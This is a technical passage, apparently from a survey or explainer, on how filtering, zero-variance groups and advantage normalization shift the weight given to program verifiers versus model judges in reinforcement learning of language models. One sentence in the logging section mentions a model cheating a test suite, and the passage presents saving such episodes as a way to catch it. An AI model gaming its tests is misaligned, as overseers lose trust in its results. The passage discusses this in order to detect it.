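An equal split between domains would also repeat some tasks many times. Each domain would get about 18 prompts per step, so the model would see all 1,690 tool-use tasks in 92 steps but would need almost 7,400 steps to see all 135,000 science questions. It would go through the tool-use tasks about 80 times in the time it took to see every science question once.

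The ratio between domains still might not be enough to determine the mix of grader types. The developers first removed tasks that the model already solved every time, then moved from easier to harder tasks within each domain. The instruction-following domain uses both program checks and a judge. If the judged tasks were harder on average, their share of the domain would rise during training even though the domain's share of the batch stayed fixed.

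The list also leaves out a separate preference stage, in which a generative reward model supplied the main reward. It compared each of the 16 responses to a prompt with the next one, and the last with the first, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. This stage also used 128 prompts per batch, and the developers followed it with a second round of training on the verifiable environments. The 4.3% therefore describes the task list for one kind of stage, not all of the model's reinforcement learning.

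### Raw counts of the example mix

In the example mix, all the raw counts are known:

| Unit | Math | Software | Chat | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| Tasks in the batch | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30% |
| Episodes | 800 | 320 | 480 | 30% |
| Generated tokens, one episode per group | 400,000 | 800,000 | 30,000 | 2.4% |

The last row is based on one episode from each group, which total 1,230,000 tokens. The full batch has 16 times as many tokens, in the same shares. The judge's share of episodes is more than twelve times its share of tokens, because a software episode is 40 times as long as a chat episode.

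Relabeling environments changes the first row even when the episodes stay the same. If the developer divided chat into letters, advice and summaries, the judge would grade 3 of 5 environments, or 60%. Dividing software into ten programming languages instead would reduce the judge's share to 1 of 12, or 8%.

The token row includes only tokens the model generated. If tool output made up 45% of each software transcript, as in the terminal sessions that Zhang and colleagues used, 40,000 generated tokens would come with about 33,000 tokens of tool output. Including that output would lower the judge's share from 2.4% to 1.6%. Including prompt tokens could raise the judge's share in a run like Nemotron 3 Nano's, where the long-document tasks allow up to 32,000 tokens of input and have a model judge. A prompt that long could add many times more tokens than the answer, particularly if the analyst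 counts it again for each of the 16 episodes.

An auditor would use the environment share to estimate how much of the design effort went into tasks that need judgment, and would include the list of environments to show how they were grouped. The task share shows how many different problems each grader covers. Episodes are the right unit for exposure, since each one gives the model another chance to find a weakness in its grader, although the model learns nothing from episodes in zero-variance groups. The auditor would use generated tokens to measure compute, and the tokens left after masking for a first estimate of how much data from each grader type entered the loss, though the loss may not weight those tokens equally.

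Even the generated-token share covers only the compute for the model in training. A judge also reads every response and may write out its reasoning before giving a score. Nemotron 3 Nano uses about 3.2 billion parameters for each token, while the judge for its long-document tasks, Qwen3-235B-A22B, uses about 22 billion, so each token the judge processed took roughly seven times as much computation as one processed by Nemotron. An estimate of compute for the whole run needs to count grading separately, or it will greatly understate the compute used for chat.

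## How filtering and zero-variance groups shift the mix

In the example mix, 40 of the 100 groups are zero-variance groups, whose advantages are all zero, but the raw counts treat them like the other 60. All 40 are math or software groups, so leaving them out raises the share of judge-graded groups from 30% to 50%. Many training programs discard zero-variance groups on purpose, at several points between the task pool and the loss.

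### How often a group is unanimous

Suppose a model passes a task with probability $p$, a program scores each attempt 0 or 1, and the $G$ attempts in a group are independent. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Both cannot happen at once, so

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Pass rate | 8 episodes per group | 16 episodes per group |
|---|---|---|
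| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 85% |

The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 0.1 gives the same result as 0.9. Larger groups help a lot at 0.9 but very little at 0.99. Two runs with the same model and tasks can therefore have different grader shares among their useful groups just because their group sizes differ.

The formula applies to one task at a time, and using a domain's average pass rate in it underestimates the share of unanimous groups. Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, sampled 8 answers to each of 5,000 math problems from a 4-billion-parameter model before training. Of these answers, 14.5% were correct. At that pass rate the formula gives 29% unanimous groups, but the actual share was 49.5% because the model almost never solved many of the problems.

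### Ties among judge scores

Ties are rare when a judge scores on a fine scale, as in the example mix. A judge that checks five equally weighted criteria has only six possible scores, so ties are much more likely, especially once most responses meet all five.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often such ties occurred in the training of an 8-billion-parameter model. A smaller judge scored 8 responses per prompt against a rubric written for that prompt. All 8 scores were identical in 24.5% of the 32,653 groups. In 95.5% of these tied groups, every response scored at least 0.8, so nearly all the ties were between responses that did well on the rubric. If the chat groups in the example mix tied as often, about 23 of the 30 would remain, and the judge's share of useful groups would be 43% instead of 50%.

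Some filters also remove groups with nearly equal rewards, which affects the two kinds of grader differently. Chen and colleagues initially removed groups with a standard deviation of 0.03 or less, then adjusted the cutoff during training. A group of 16 binary rewards with at least one pass and one failure always has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Chat groups in the example mix have a standard deviation of 0.1. A cutoff of 0.15 would therefore keep every mixed math and software group and discard every chat group, reducing the judge's share from 50% to zero.

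A small bonus can have the opposite effect and break a tie. Zhang and Stratos (2026), in *ReNCE*, give a wrong math answer a reward of 0.1 if it is in the required box. A group of eight wrong answers, three of them boxed, then has varying rewards. A filter based on correctness would discard this group, but one based on rewards would keep it, and the model would learn only about formatting from it.

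### Filters from the task pool to the batch

The earliest filter removes tasks that the model already solves, as NVIDIA did before training Nemotron 3 Nano. The difficulty estimates behind such filters are often unreliable, as Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* They used 1,023 math problems and a model with half a billion parameters. When they identified the hard problems using 8 to 16 attempts at each, repeated selections overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.73 (problems on both lists divided by problems on either). They projected that an overlap of 0.90 would take about 242 attempts per problem. An earlier study's selection rule had excluded 218 problems because they earned no reward in training, but the model solved 116 of them at least once when given 128 attempts at each.

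Developers can also remove tasks during training. Zhang and Stratos permanently drop a problem once more than 80% of its attempts succeed, which with 8 attempts means 7 or 8 successes. A problem with a true pass rate of 70% has about a one-in-four chance of being dropped each time it comes up, although 94% of its groups would contain both successes and failures. They tested the rule only on math. Their formula counts the responses that share the group's highest reward, and a fine-grained judge usually gives that reward to only one response. In a run that combined math with judge-graded chat, the rule would therefore shrink the math pool and leave chat untouched.

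A difficulty curriculum changes which tasks the model sees over time. Zhang and Stratos train only on problems where at most half the attempts succeed. Hard problems enter once the model begins to solve them, and easy ones leave. In *Where Groups Split*, Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026) instead try to predict which tasks will become useful. They train a trial copy of the model on 512 tasks and compare its pass rate on every task with the original model's. In the main run, they give more weight to tasks that moved from almost certain failure to mixed results.

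In a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on math, this raised the proportion of mixed groups from 45.8% to 60.7% and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The trial and its measurements used 14.7% as many episodes as the main run. If the proportion of mixed groups rose by the same factor among the example mix's verifier-graded tasks and chat stayed the same, the judge's share of useful groups would fall from 50% to about 43%.

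Another approach is to filter prompts just before sampling. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to estimate the model's current success rate on each prompt. After 100 steps of warm-up, the training program samples only prompts with an estimate between 0.2 and 0.8. The skipped prompts produce no episodes, so an episode log cannot show how many tasks of each grader type the filter removed.

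Zhao and colleagues also worked only on math, and their range would work poorly with a judge. In the run by Chen and colleagues, every response scored at least 0.8 in about three quarters of the groups. A filter that kept only groups with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8 would discard these groups, even though the scores still varied in most of them.

Dynamic sampling comes last, after the model has written its answers and the grader has scored them. It discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then draws more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) introduced it as one of several changes to GRPO. Adding it to the other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 42% to 50%.

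Generating the discarded groups still takes compute. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, generating episodes took 192 seconds per step with DAPO, compared with 104 with plain GRPO and 103 with their own filter. *DAPO* reports that its run reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling, so the method can shorten training even when each step takes longer.

The version that Ellison and colleagues tested draws the same prompt again, up to a limit, instead of moving on to another prompt. This preserves the original mix of tasks as long as every prompt gives a mixed group within that limit. At a pass rate of 0.99 and 16 episodes per group, getting a mixed group takes almost 7 tries on average.

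### What filtering does to the example mix

If $d_k$ is grader type $k$'s share of the groups drawn and $v_k$ is the fraction of those groups with varying rewards, its share of useful groups is

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{d_k v_k}{\sum_m d_m v_m}$$

In the example mix, the judge's share becomes $0.3 \times 1$ divided by $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 1$, or 50%.

| Groups | Math | Software | Chat | Judge's share |
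|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30% |
| Left after filtering | 20 | 10 | 30 | 50% |
| Refilled to 100 from the same pool | 33 | 17 | 50 | 50% |
| Refilled to a quota for each domain | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30% |

Refilling the batch doesn't restore the original mix, because the new groups come from the same pool and pass through the same filter. It takes about 167 groups to get 100 useful ones, and on average 50 of those 100 are chat, though the judge's share of the groups generated is still 30%.

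A quota for each domain prevents the shift only if it applies after filtering. If the program always draws math, software and chat in the ratio 50:20:30 and then filters, the judge still grades half the useful groups. To keep that ratio after filtering, the program has to continue drawing until it has 50 useful math groups, 20 useful software groups and 30 useful chat groups. That takes 125 math, 40 software and 30 chat groups on average. The judge's share of useful groups then stays at 30%, but its share of all generated groups falls to 15%.

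Statements like NVIDIA's that every Nemotron 3 Nano batch had a fixed ratio between domains are hard to interpret without knowing whether the ratio was set before or after filtering. Even if it was set after filtering, the mix of graders within a domain can still change.

In the example mix, filtering also raises the judge's token share from 2.4% of generated tokens to 5.1% of tokens in useful groups.

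### Measured survival rates

The survival rates in the example mix, 40% for math and 50% for software, are realistic. Yoo and colleagues recorded what happened to 256 math prompts per step, with 8 answers each, over the first 200 steps of GRPO:

| Model size | Mixed | All correct | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 34% | 5% | 61% |
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 49% | 21% | 30% |

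Ellison and colleagues found similar rates when they drew prompts uniformly over whole runs. Among math groups, 45.8% were mixed at 1.7 billion parameters and 53.4% at 4 billion. For logic puzzles, the rates were 37.2% and 42.8%.

If the 70 verifier-graded groups in the example mix survived at the rates in the table and no chat group tied, the judge's share of useful groups would be between 47% and 56%. If the verifier-graded groups survived at the largest model's rate and chat groups tied as often as Chen and colleagues measured, the judge's share would be 40%. These rates come from separate runs with different models, so they indicate only how large the shift could plausibly be in a mixed run.

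### Saturation inside a rubric

A judged group can get through every filter even when much of its rubric contributes nothing to training. A criterion that all the responses pass, or all fail, adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out of the advantages.

*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rubric criteria were inactive, meaning that every response passed them or every response failed them. It tested two models on 1,300 prompts. Depending on the model and dataset, 17–26% of the criteria were passed by every response and another 20–33% were failed by every response. Together these criteria had 45–51% of the weight within their categories. Criteria that experts considered important were about as likely to be inactive as the rest. *RuACT* (2026), by researchers at Zhejiang University and Huawei, reports a higher share of inactive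 criteria in training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with 36% passed by every response and 25% failed by every response.

POW3R, the method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, moves weight toward the criteria that still distinguish responses. After each pass through the data, it calculates the variance $v_j$ of the pass/fail verdicts on each criterion $j$ and adjusts the criterion's original weight $w_j$:

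$$\tilde{w}_j = w_j\,(1 - \lambda + \lambda \rho_j), \qquad \rho_j = \frac{\sqrt{v_j + \epsilon}}{\text{weighted average of } \sqrt{v + \epsilon} \text{ in the category}}$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights respond, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the ratio stable. POW3R also limits each adjustment, smooths it over time and rescales the weights so that every category keeps its share of the reward.

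For example, a category might have three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2. Suppose all responses pass the first, half pass the second, and none pass the third. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and we ignore $\epsilon$, the limits and the smoothing, the weights become 2.5, 6.5 and 1. The second criterion, the only one that distinguishes the responses, goes from 30% of the weight to 65%.

In tests with three models on each of two datasets, POW3R beat other ways of combining the criteria in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. Other researchers found smaller gains. A similar reweighting method in *RuACT* improved on plain GRPO by 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters and 0.2 at 1.7 billion. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), POW3R scored about 0.9 points higher than plain GRPO, and the paper's new method scored 0.8 points higher than POW3R.

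*RuACT* points out that reweighting can't make a criterion with the same verdict for every response affect the advantages, because it cancels out at any weight. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation, taking weight away from such a criterion in a single-category rubric doesn't change the advantages either. POW3R therefore helps mainly by changing the relative weights of criteria whose verdicts still vary, including those in different categories.

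POW3R can change a reward's weights during training, so grader shares calculated from the original weights may be wrong. Suppose a judge's rubric score has a weight of 0.7 and a code check has a weight of 0.3, both in the same category. Once every response passes the code check, POW3R moves weight from the check to the judge without anyone editing the reward. An analyst who splits rewards by weight therefore needs the weights from each stage of the run.

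When every response passes a criterion, *RuACT* splits it into finer criteria that share its original weight. This raised the share of response pairs with different rewards from 66% to 89%, and agreement with an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%. Shuffling the new criteria gave different rewards to slightly more pairs (90%) but lowered agreement to 53.6%. More variation in rewards is therefore not always a better signal, but it keeps judged groups in the batch and so raises the share of the batch that a judge grades.

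### Drift during training

A grader's share of useful groups changes as the model improves, even if the developer changes nothing. Suppose all 70 verifier-graded tasks in the example mix had the same pass rate, and the scores within a chat group never all tied. The judge's share would be 74% at a pass rate of 1%, 30% at 50%, and 74% again at 99%. So if the tasks start out hard, the judge's share falls early in training and rises again later.

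Before training, 49.5% of the groups from Yoo and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model were all wrong and almost none were all correct. Over the first 200 steps, an average of 30% were all wrong and 21% were all correct. The proportion of mixed groups hardly changed, but more of the lost groups came from problems the model had mastered. The proportion of all-correct groups also kept rising in the run that *DAPO* describes.

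A large gain in accuracy can make a task less useful. In an example from Ellison and colleagues, one task's pass rate rises from 5% to 20% and another's from 55% to 92%. With 8 episodes per group, the chance that a group contains both passes and failures increases from 34% to 83% for the harder task and falls from 99% to 49% for the easier one. Chakma and colleagues note that the prompts that contribute late in training may differ from those that contributed earlier. The average reward of the surviving groups is therefore a poor measure of progress.

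Judged groups can also drop out over time. Chen and colleagues tested a schedule that alternated, in fixed-length phases, between training the model and training it to write rubrics. On 100 fixed prompts, 27–32% of groups had tied scores up to step 800, but 44% did at step 1,000. With their own method, which returns to rubric training when scores saturate, ties stayed between 22% and 29%, although the average spread of scores still shrank. The judge's share rises late in a run if the verifiable tasks saturate faster than the rubrics, and falls if they saturate more slowly.

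To follow these changes, a training log needs the following for each grader type at every step:

- the number of tasks drawn, skipped before sampling and permanently removed, with the rule that removed them
- the number of groups generated, and how many were mixed, tied at a high score or tied at a low score
- the cutoff for a tie, and the mean and standard deviation of each group's rewards
- the verdict on each rubric criterion and its current weight
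- any quota for each domain, and whether it applies before or after filtering

Some of the discarded all-pass episodes are also worth saving for inspection. If the model cheats the test suite in all 16 episodes, they all pass and the filter discards the group, just as it would if the model had mastered the task.

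## How advantage normalization changes each grader's weight

Filtering leaves 60 useful groups in the example mix, and the judge graded half of them. How much each group counts depends on the formula that turns rewards into advantages. Every math and software reward in these groups is half a point from its group's mean, while a chat score is typically a tenth of a point away. If the training program only subtracts the mean, a chat episode gets about a fifth of the weight of a math episode. If it also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, the two episodes get the same weight.

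### What the division does to binary and graded rewards

When a fraction $p$ of a group passes a 0-or-1 check, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, put these values into GRPO's formula and get

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

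In an evenly split group, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one episode in 16 passes, it gets +3.9 and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would give +0.94 and −0.06. With the division, a lone success has an advantage almost four times as large as a success in an evenly split group. Without it, the advantage would be less than twice as large. The same ratios apply to a lone failure among 15 passes.

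With a judge's scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation discards the size of the differences. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares a group with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 to a group with rewards of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. Both groups get advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, although the scores in the second group differ by at most 0.02.

A difference of 0.02 between the judge's scores may reflect real quality or noise. Suppose 16 chat responses are equally good and their scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.03. With mean subtraction alone, this group has 6% of the weight of a math group in which half the responses are correct. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the two groups equal weight. Random errors tend to cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias does not. For example, if the judge slightly prefers longer responses, that preference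 gets full weight whenever the responses are otherwise equal.

### Three shares for the same judge

To compare groups whose rewards have different distributions, we can use the root-mean-square advantage: square the advantages, average them and take the square root. It equals the reward's standard deviation $\sigma$ when the program only subtracts the mean, and exactly 1 after the division. The example mix has 30 useful groups from verifiers and 30 from the judge, so the shares follow directly:

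| Weight given to each group | Math or software | Chat | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, $\sigma^2$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 3.8% |
| Reward standard deviation, $\sigma$ (mean subtraction only) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.7% |
| Advantage after dividing by $\sigma$ | 1 | 1 | 50% |

(Averaging absolute advantages instead would give slightly lower figures if the chat scores follow a bell curve: about 14% with mean subtraction and 44% after the division.)

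Reward variance measures how much reward an update stands to gain. Suppose a small update raises the log-probability of each episode by $\eta A_i$. To first order, the group's expected reward then rises by

$$\Delta \bar r \approx \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,(r_i - \bar r) = \begin{cases} \eta\,\sigma^2 & \text{if } A_i = r_i - \bar r \\ \eta\,\sigma & \text{if } A_i = (r_i - \bar r)/\sigma \end{cases}$$

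This is an idealization, because a real update changes parameters that all episodes share, but it shows why variance is a sound unit for centered rewards, which have only the mean subtracted. With centered rewards, the judge accounts for 16.7% of the pressure on episodes and 3.8% of the expected gain in reward. When rewards are also divided by their standard deviation, the judge accounts for 50% of the pressure and 16.7% of the gain, and its share of raw variance matches neither figure.

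If the judge in the example mix scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its scores would be 1 and its share of reward variance would rise from 3.8% to 80%. In a run that only centers rewards, the judge would then dominate the updates. In a run that also divides by the standard deviation, every advantage would stay the same, and an analyst who tracked raw variance would wrongly conclude that the judge had come to dominate.

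### Centering without the division

Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", subtracts the mean and leaves out the division. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive what this changes for binary rewards. Let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average directions that make the correct and the incorrect episodes more likely. One group's update is then

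$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

They call the GRPO result the group-standard-deviation identity. Even after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, an evenly split group moves the model more than a lopsided one. A group with one success in 16 has 48% of the coefficient of an evenly split group under GRPO and 23% under Dr. GRPO. In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) derive the same $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ factor and warn that it does not by itself determine the size of the gradient, because the difference between the two directions also depends on the question and the model.

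With large groups, the division also changes the training objective from the success rate $p$ (Dr. GRPO) to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO). The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at either 5% or 95%. Bay and Yearick applied this to the solve rates of 215,608 Big-Math problems and found that the division raised the contribution of problems with extreme solve rates from 13.9% to 24.7% of the gradient.

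Centering gives the judge in the example mix its 16.7% share. It also makes the range of each grader's scores act as a hidden weight, which a developer can change by accident when replacing one judge with another.

### Other ways to set the scale

TreeRPO uses a program for grading, but its rewards for intermediate steps are continuous, so it needs a denominator for continuous rewards. The model's solution branches into several continuations at each step, a verifier checks the finished branches, and each intermediate step gets the average reward of the branches below it. Yang and colleagues divide the centered rewards by $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean reward. Because this denominator depends only on the mean, two groups with the same mean keep their difference in spread.

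This denominator is the variance of a binary reward, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. For binary rewards it gives $1/p$ for a success and $-1/(1-p)$ for a failure, so a lone success among 16 gets an advantage of 16 instead of 3.9. A judge's weight depends on how lenient it is. The judge's share is 16.7% if the chat groups in the example mix average 0.5, the same as with centering, and rises to 36% if they average 0.9 with the same spread.

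After 360 steps on 7,500 math problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with TreeRPO averaged 2.9 points higher across four benchmarks than one trained with GRPO, and its responses were 18.1% shorter. The comparison tests the whole method, so the gain may come from the branching rather than the denominator.

A program can instead use one scale for each task type. *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes EMA-GRPO, which replaces the group's standard deviation with a running estimate for the task. Chat groups with unusually similar scores then have smaller advantages than other chat groups, so noise gets less weight. The balance between graders depends on how the program computes the estimate. If it averages the standard deviations of only the groups with nonzero variance, the judge's share in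 the example mix is 50%. If it also includes the zero-variance groups, the estimates for math and software fall, their remaining groups gain weight, and the judge's share returns to 30%, its share of the groups drawn.

Batch-wide scaling divides every centered advantage by the same number. This can make training more stable, but it doesn't change the ratio between graders, so the judge's share stays at 16.7%. If the program has already divided by each group's standard deviation, the judge's share stays at 50%.

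Chen and colleagues propose a method that ignores reward sizes altogether. Their program ranks the $N$ episodes in a group and maps the ranks onto a bell curve:

$$A_i = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{rank}(r_i) - \tfrac12}{N}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a fraction into the matching point on a standard normal distribution, and tied episodes get the average of their values. This limits outliers. In a group of 8, the largest possible advantage is 1.53, versus 2.65 under GRPO. In a group of 16, a lone success gets an advantage of 1.9 instead of 3.9.

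Ties reduce the spread of binary rewards, while 16 distinct chat scores spread across the whole curve, so the judge's share in the example mix rises slightly, to 55%. Ranking does not help with noise either, because it spreads 16 nearly equal scores as widely as 16 very different ones.

The tests used an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. The full method, which also redistributes credit among the tokens of an episode, beat GRPO by 3.6, 4.4 and 7.8 points on three benchmarks. Replacing the rank map with GRPO's normalization lowered the scores on those benchmarks by 4.5, 4.4 and 6.05 points. The full method scored 0.9 points below the untrained model on ZeroBench and 8.5 points below it on WeMath. The test without the rank map did not include these two benchmarks.

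| Scaling rule | Typical advantage, math or software | Typical advantage, chat | Judge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only (Dr. GRPO) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 16.7% |
| Centering, then batch-wide scaling | 1.8 | 0.36 | 16.7% |
| TreeRPO's denominator, chat mean 0.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 16.7% |
| TreeRPO's denominator, chat mean 0.9 | 2 | 1.1 | 36% |
| Task-wise scale, all groups | 2.5 math, 2 software | 1 | 30% |
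| Task-wise scale, useful groups only | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Group standard deviation (GRPO) | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Rank map | 0.78 | 0.96 | 55% |

### Advantage clipping

Advantage clipping sets any advantage beyond a fixed limit to that limit. It is separate from the clip in GRPO's loss, which applies to token probabilities. A limit of ±2 on normalized advantages does not change the example mix's binary groups, since all their advantages are ±1. In other binary groups of 16, it shrinks the advantages of successes when three or fewer episodes pass and of failures when three or fewer fail. Few chat scores lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so the clip mostly reduces the weight of verifier-graded tasks that are very hard or almost solved.

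Clipping also unbalances the advantages within a group. When it cuts a lone success's advantage from 3.9 to 2, that advantage no longer offsets those of the 15 failures, which still add up to −3.9. The group's update then works more to lower the probability of the model's responses than to raise it. The rank map avoids this because its advantages always add up to zero.

Clipping has a different effect on centered rewards. A limit of ±0.2 would cut every math and software advantage in the example mix from 0.5 to 0.2 and leave most chat advantages unchanged, doubling the judge's share to about 33%. A log therefore needs to include the limit and whether the program applies it before or after scaling.

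### Is the division a flaw?

Critics call the effect a difficulty bias because GRPO gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, even though the developer wants a higher success rate. Li and colleagues leave the division out of their own method, which adjusts the baseline according to how confident the model was in its correct answers. They report that combining this adjustment with the division over-regularized training. This result is a reason to avoid the combination, but it is weak evidence about the division's effect in ordinary GRPO.

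Defenders of advantage normalization see the extra weight on hard tasks as useful. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the success rates of the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them. In a language model, prompts share parameters and progress on one can help another, so the difference might be less clear in a real run.

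Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, provide a more principled case for emphasizing hard tasks. They study pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. When training also penalizes drift from the original model, optimizing pass@k is equivalent to ordinary training with each prompt's reward multiplied by

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1}$$

where $p^*$ is the success rate of the optimal model. For $k=4$, the multiplier is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at 90%. GRPO's division gives both prompts the same factor of 3.3. The pass@k result therefore supports extra weight on hard tasks but not on tasks that the model has nearly mastered, which get an equal boost from the division.

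Evidence also supports concentrating on tasks of medium difficulty. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small network to predict which questions would give the most varied rewards and sampled those more often. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 52.6% accuracy, against 48.3% with ordinary GRPO, and matched GRPO's final accuracy in about half as many steps. Both runs divided by the standard deviation, so choosing better questions can help even without removing that division.

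All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, where a small standard deviation means that a task is very hard or very easy. For a judge, it may only mean that the responses are similar or that the judge uses a narrow range of scores. The argument about hard tasks is therefore not a reason to scale up a judge's small score differences. A developer could keep dividing by the standard deviation for verifiers and use a task-wise scale for judges, though the estimate used to set that scale would still determine the balance between the two grader types.

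### Several rewards in one episode

When an episode has several rewards, GRPO adds them before normalizing. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this weights each reward by its standard deviation. The final division applies to the whole sum, so it doesn't change the rewards' relative weights.

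GDPO, a variant of GRPO, normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results. The earlier hybrid reward gave a judge a weight of 0.7 and a code check a weight of 0.3, and their weighted standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.15. Normalizing the sum therefore gives the judge 32% of the weight, while normalizing each part first gives it the intended 70%.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning at Apple, compares the two directly. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model with equally weighted rewards for accurate statements, coverage of a reference caption and good writing.

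| Model | DCScore (accuracy and coverage) | CaptionQA (usefulness) | CapArena (head-to-head preference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Sum normalized | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Each reward normalized | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Normalizing the sum of the three rewards left the model worse on all three benchmarks than it was before training. Models graded all three rewards, so the test shows that normalizing each reward separately can matter a great deal, but not what happens when doing so shifts weight between a program and a judge.

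Meituan's LongCat-Flash is closer to that case. Bai and colleagues trained it on math, code, instruction following and writing in one run, with two or three rewards per task. A program checks some instructions and a model scores others against a rubric. Writing gets a rubric score, a reward-model score and a length reward. Their method, RDPO, processes these rewards in three steps:

1. It sorts the scores for each reward within a group, compresses large gaps with a logarithm, and maps the resulting positions onto a bell curve. Unlike a pure ranking, this keeps some information about the size of the gaps.
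2. It applies whitening, a transformation that removes the correlation between rewards for the same task.
3. It adds the results and normalizes them across the batch.

Whitening matters for grader shares because two models often reward the same qualities. Suppose the rubric and reward-model scores for a piece of writing have a correlation of 0.8, and neither correlates with the length reward. If all three have a standard deviation of 1, the sum of the two model scores has a standard deviation of 1.9, which gives the models 65% of the weight and the length reward 35%. After whitening, the sum's standard deviation falls to 1.4 and the models' share falls to 59%.

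On LongCat-Flash, RDPO beat GRPO on a writing benchmark (87.6 against 84.1) and on the creative prompts (89.0 against 82.5) and hard prompts (76.1 against 65.8) of ArenaHard, which compares responses in pairs. Results on reasoning and code were mixed, with RDPO scoring higher on LiveCodeBench (63.8 against 60.9) but slightly lower on GPQA, a set of science questions (67.8 against 68.5). On a smaller model, where GDPO was also tested, RDPO scored highest on instruction following (83.6, against 78.6 for GDPO and 76.5 for GRPO). It scored lowest on creative writing (21.5, against 24.0 for GDPO and 26.1 for GRPO), and all three methods left the model below its score of 30.1 before training.

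*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduces HERO, a method that gives a verifier priority over a reward model. HERO rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow band around 0 for answers the verifier rejects and around 1 for answers it accepts. With a band of ±0.05, a rejected answer can never score above an accepted one.

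In a group with both correct and incorrect answers, the reward model accounts for less than 1% of the variance. But when the verifier gives every answer the same verdict, only the reward model's scores vary, and dividing by the standard deviation scales them to unit variance. If a developer used HERO for all the math in the example mix, the 30 zero-variance math groups would become useful. Models would then determine the advantages in 60 of 90 useful groups, or 67%. With centering only, their share would be about 20%.

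HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a weight that rises with the spread of the reward model's scores. GRPO's division would cancel this weight, so it can matter only if the program skips the division or applies the weight afterwards. Adding the weight raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of problems whose answers are hard for programs to check. Simple weighted sums of the verifier's and reward model's scores reached 60.2% to 61.4%. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 66.3% on this and a similar benchmark when trained with HERO, 57.1% with the verifier alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone.

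Developers can also adjust the scales by hand. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the developers multiply the average by five to get a rubric score from 5 to 25. Some tasks also have a program check that returns 0 or 1, which the developers multiply by 25. They combine the two scores at 9:1 in favor of the rubric.

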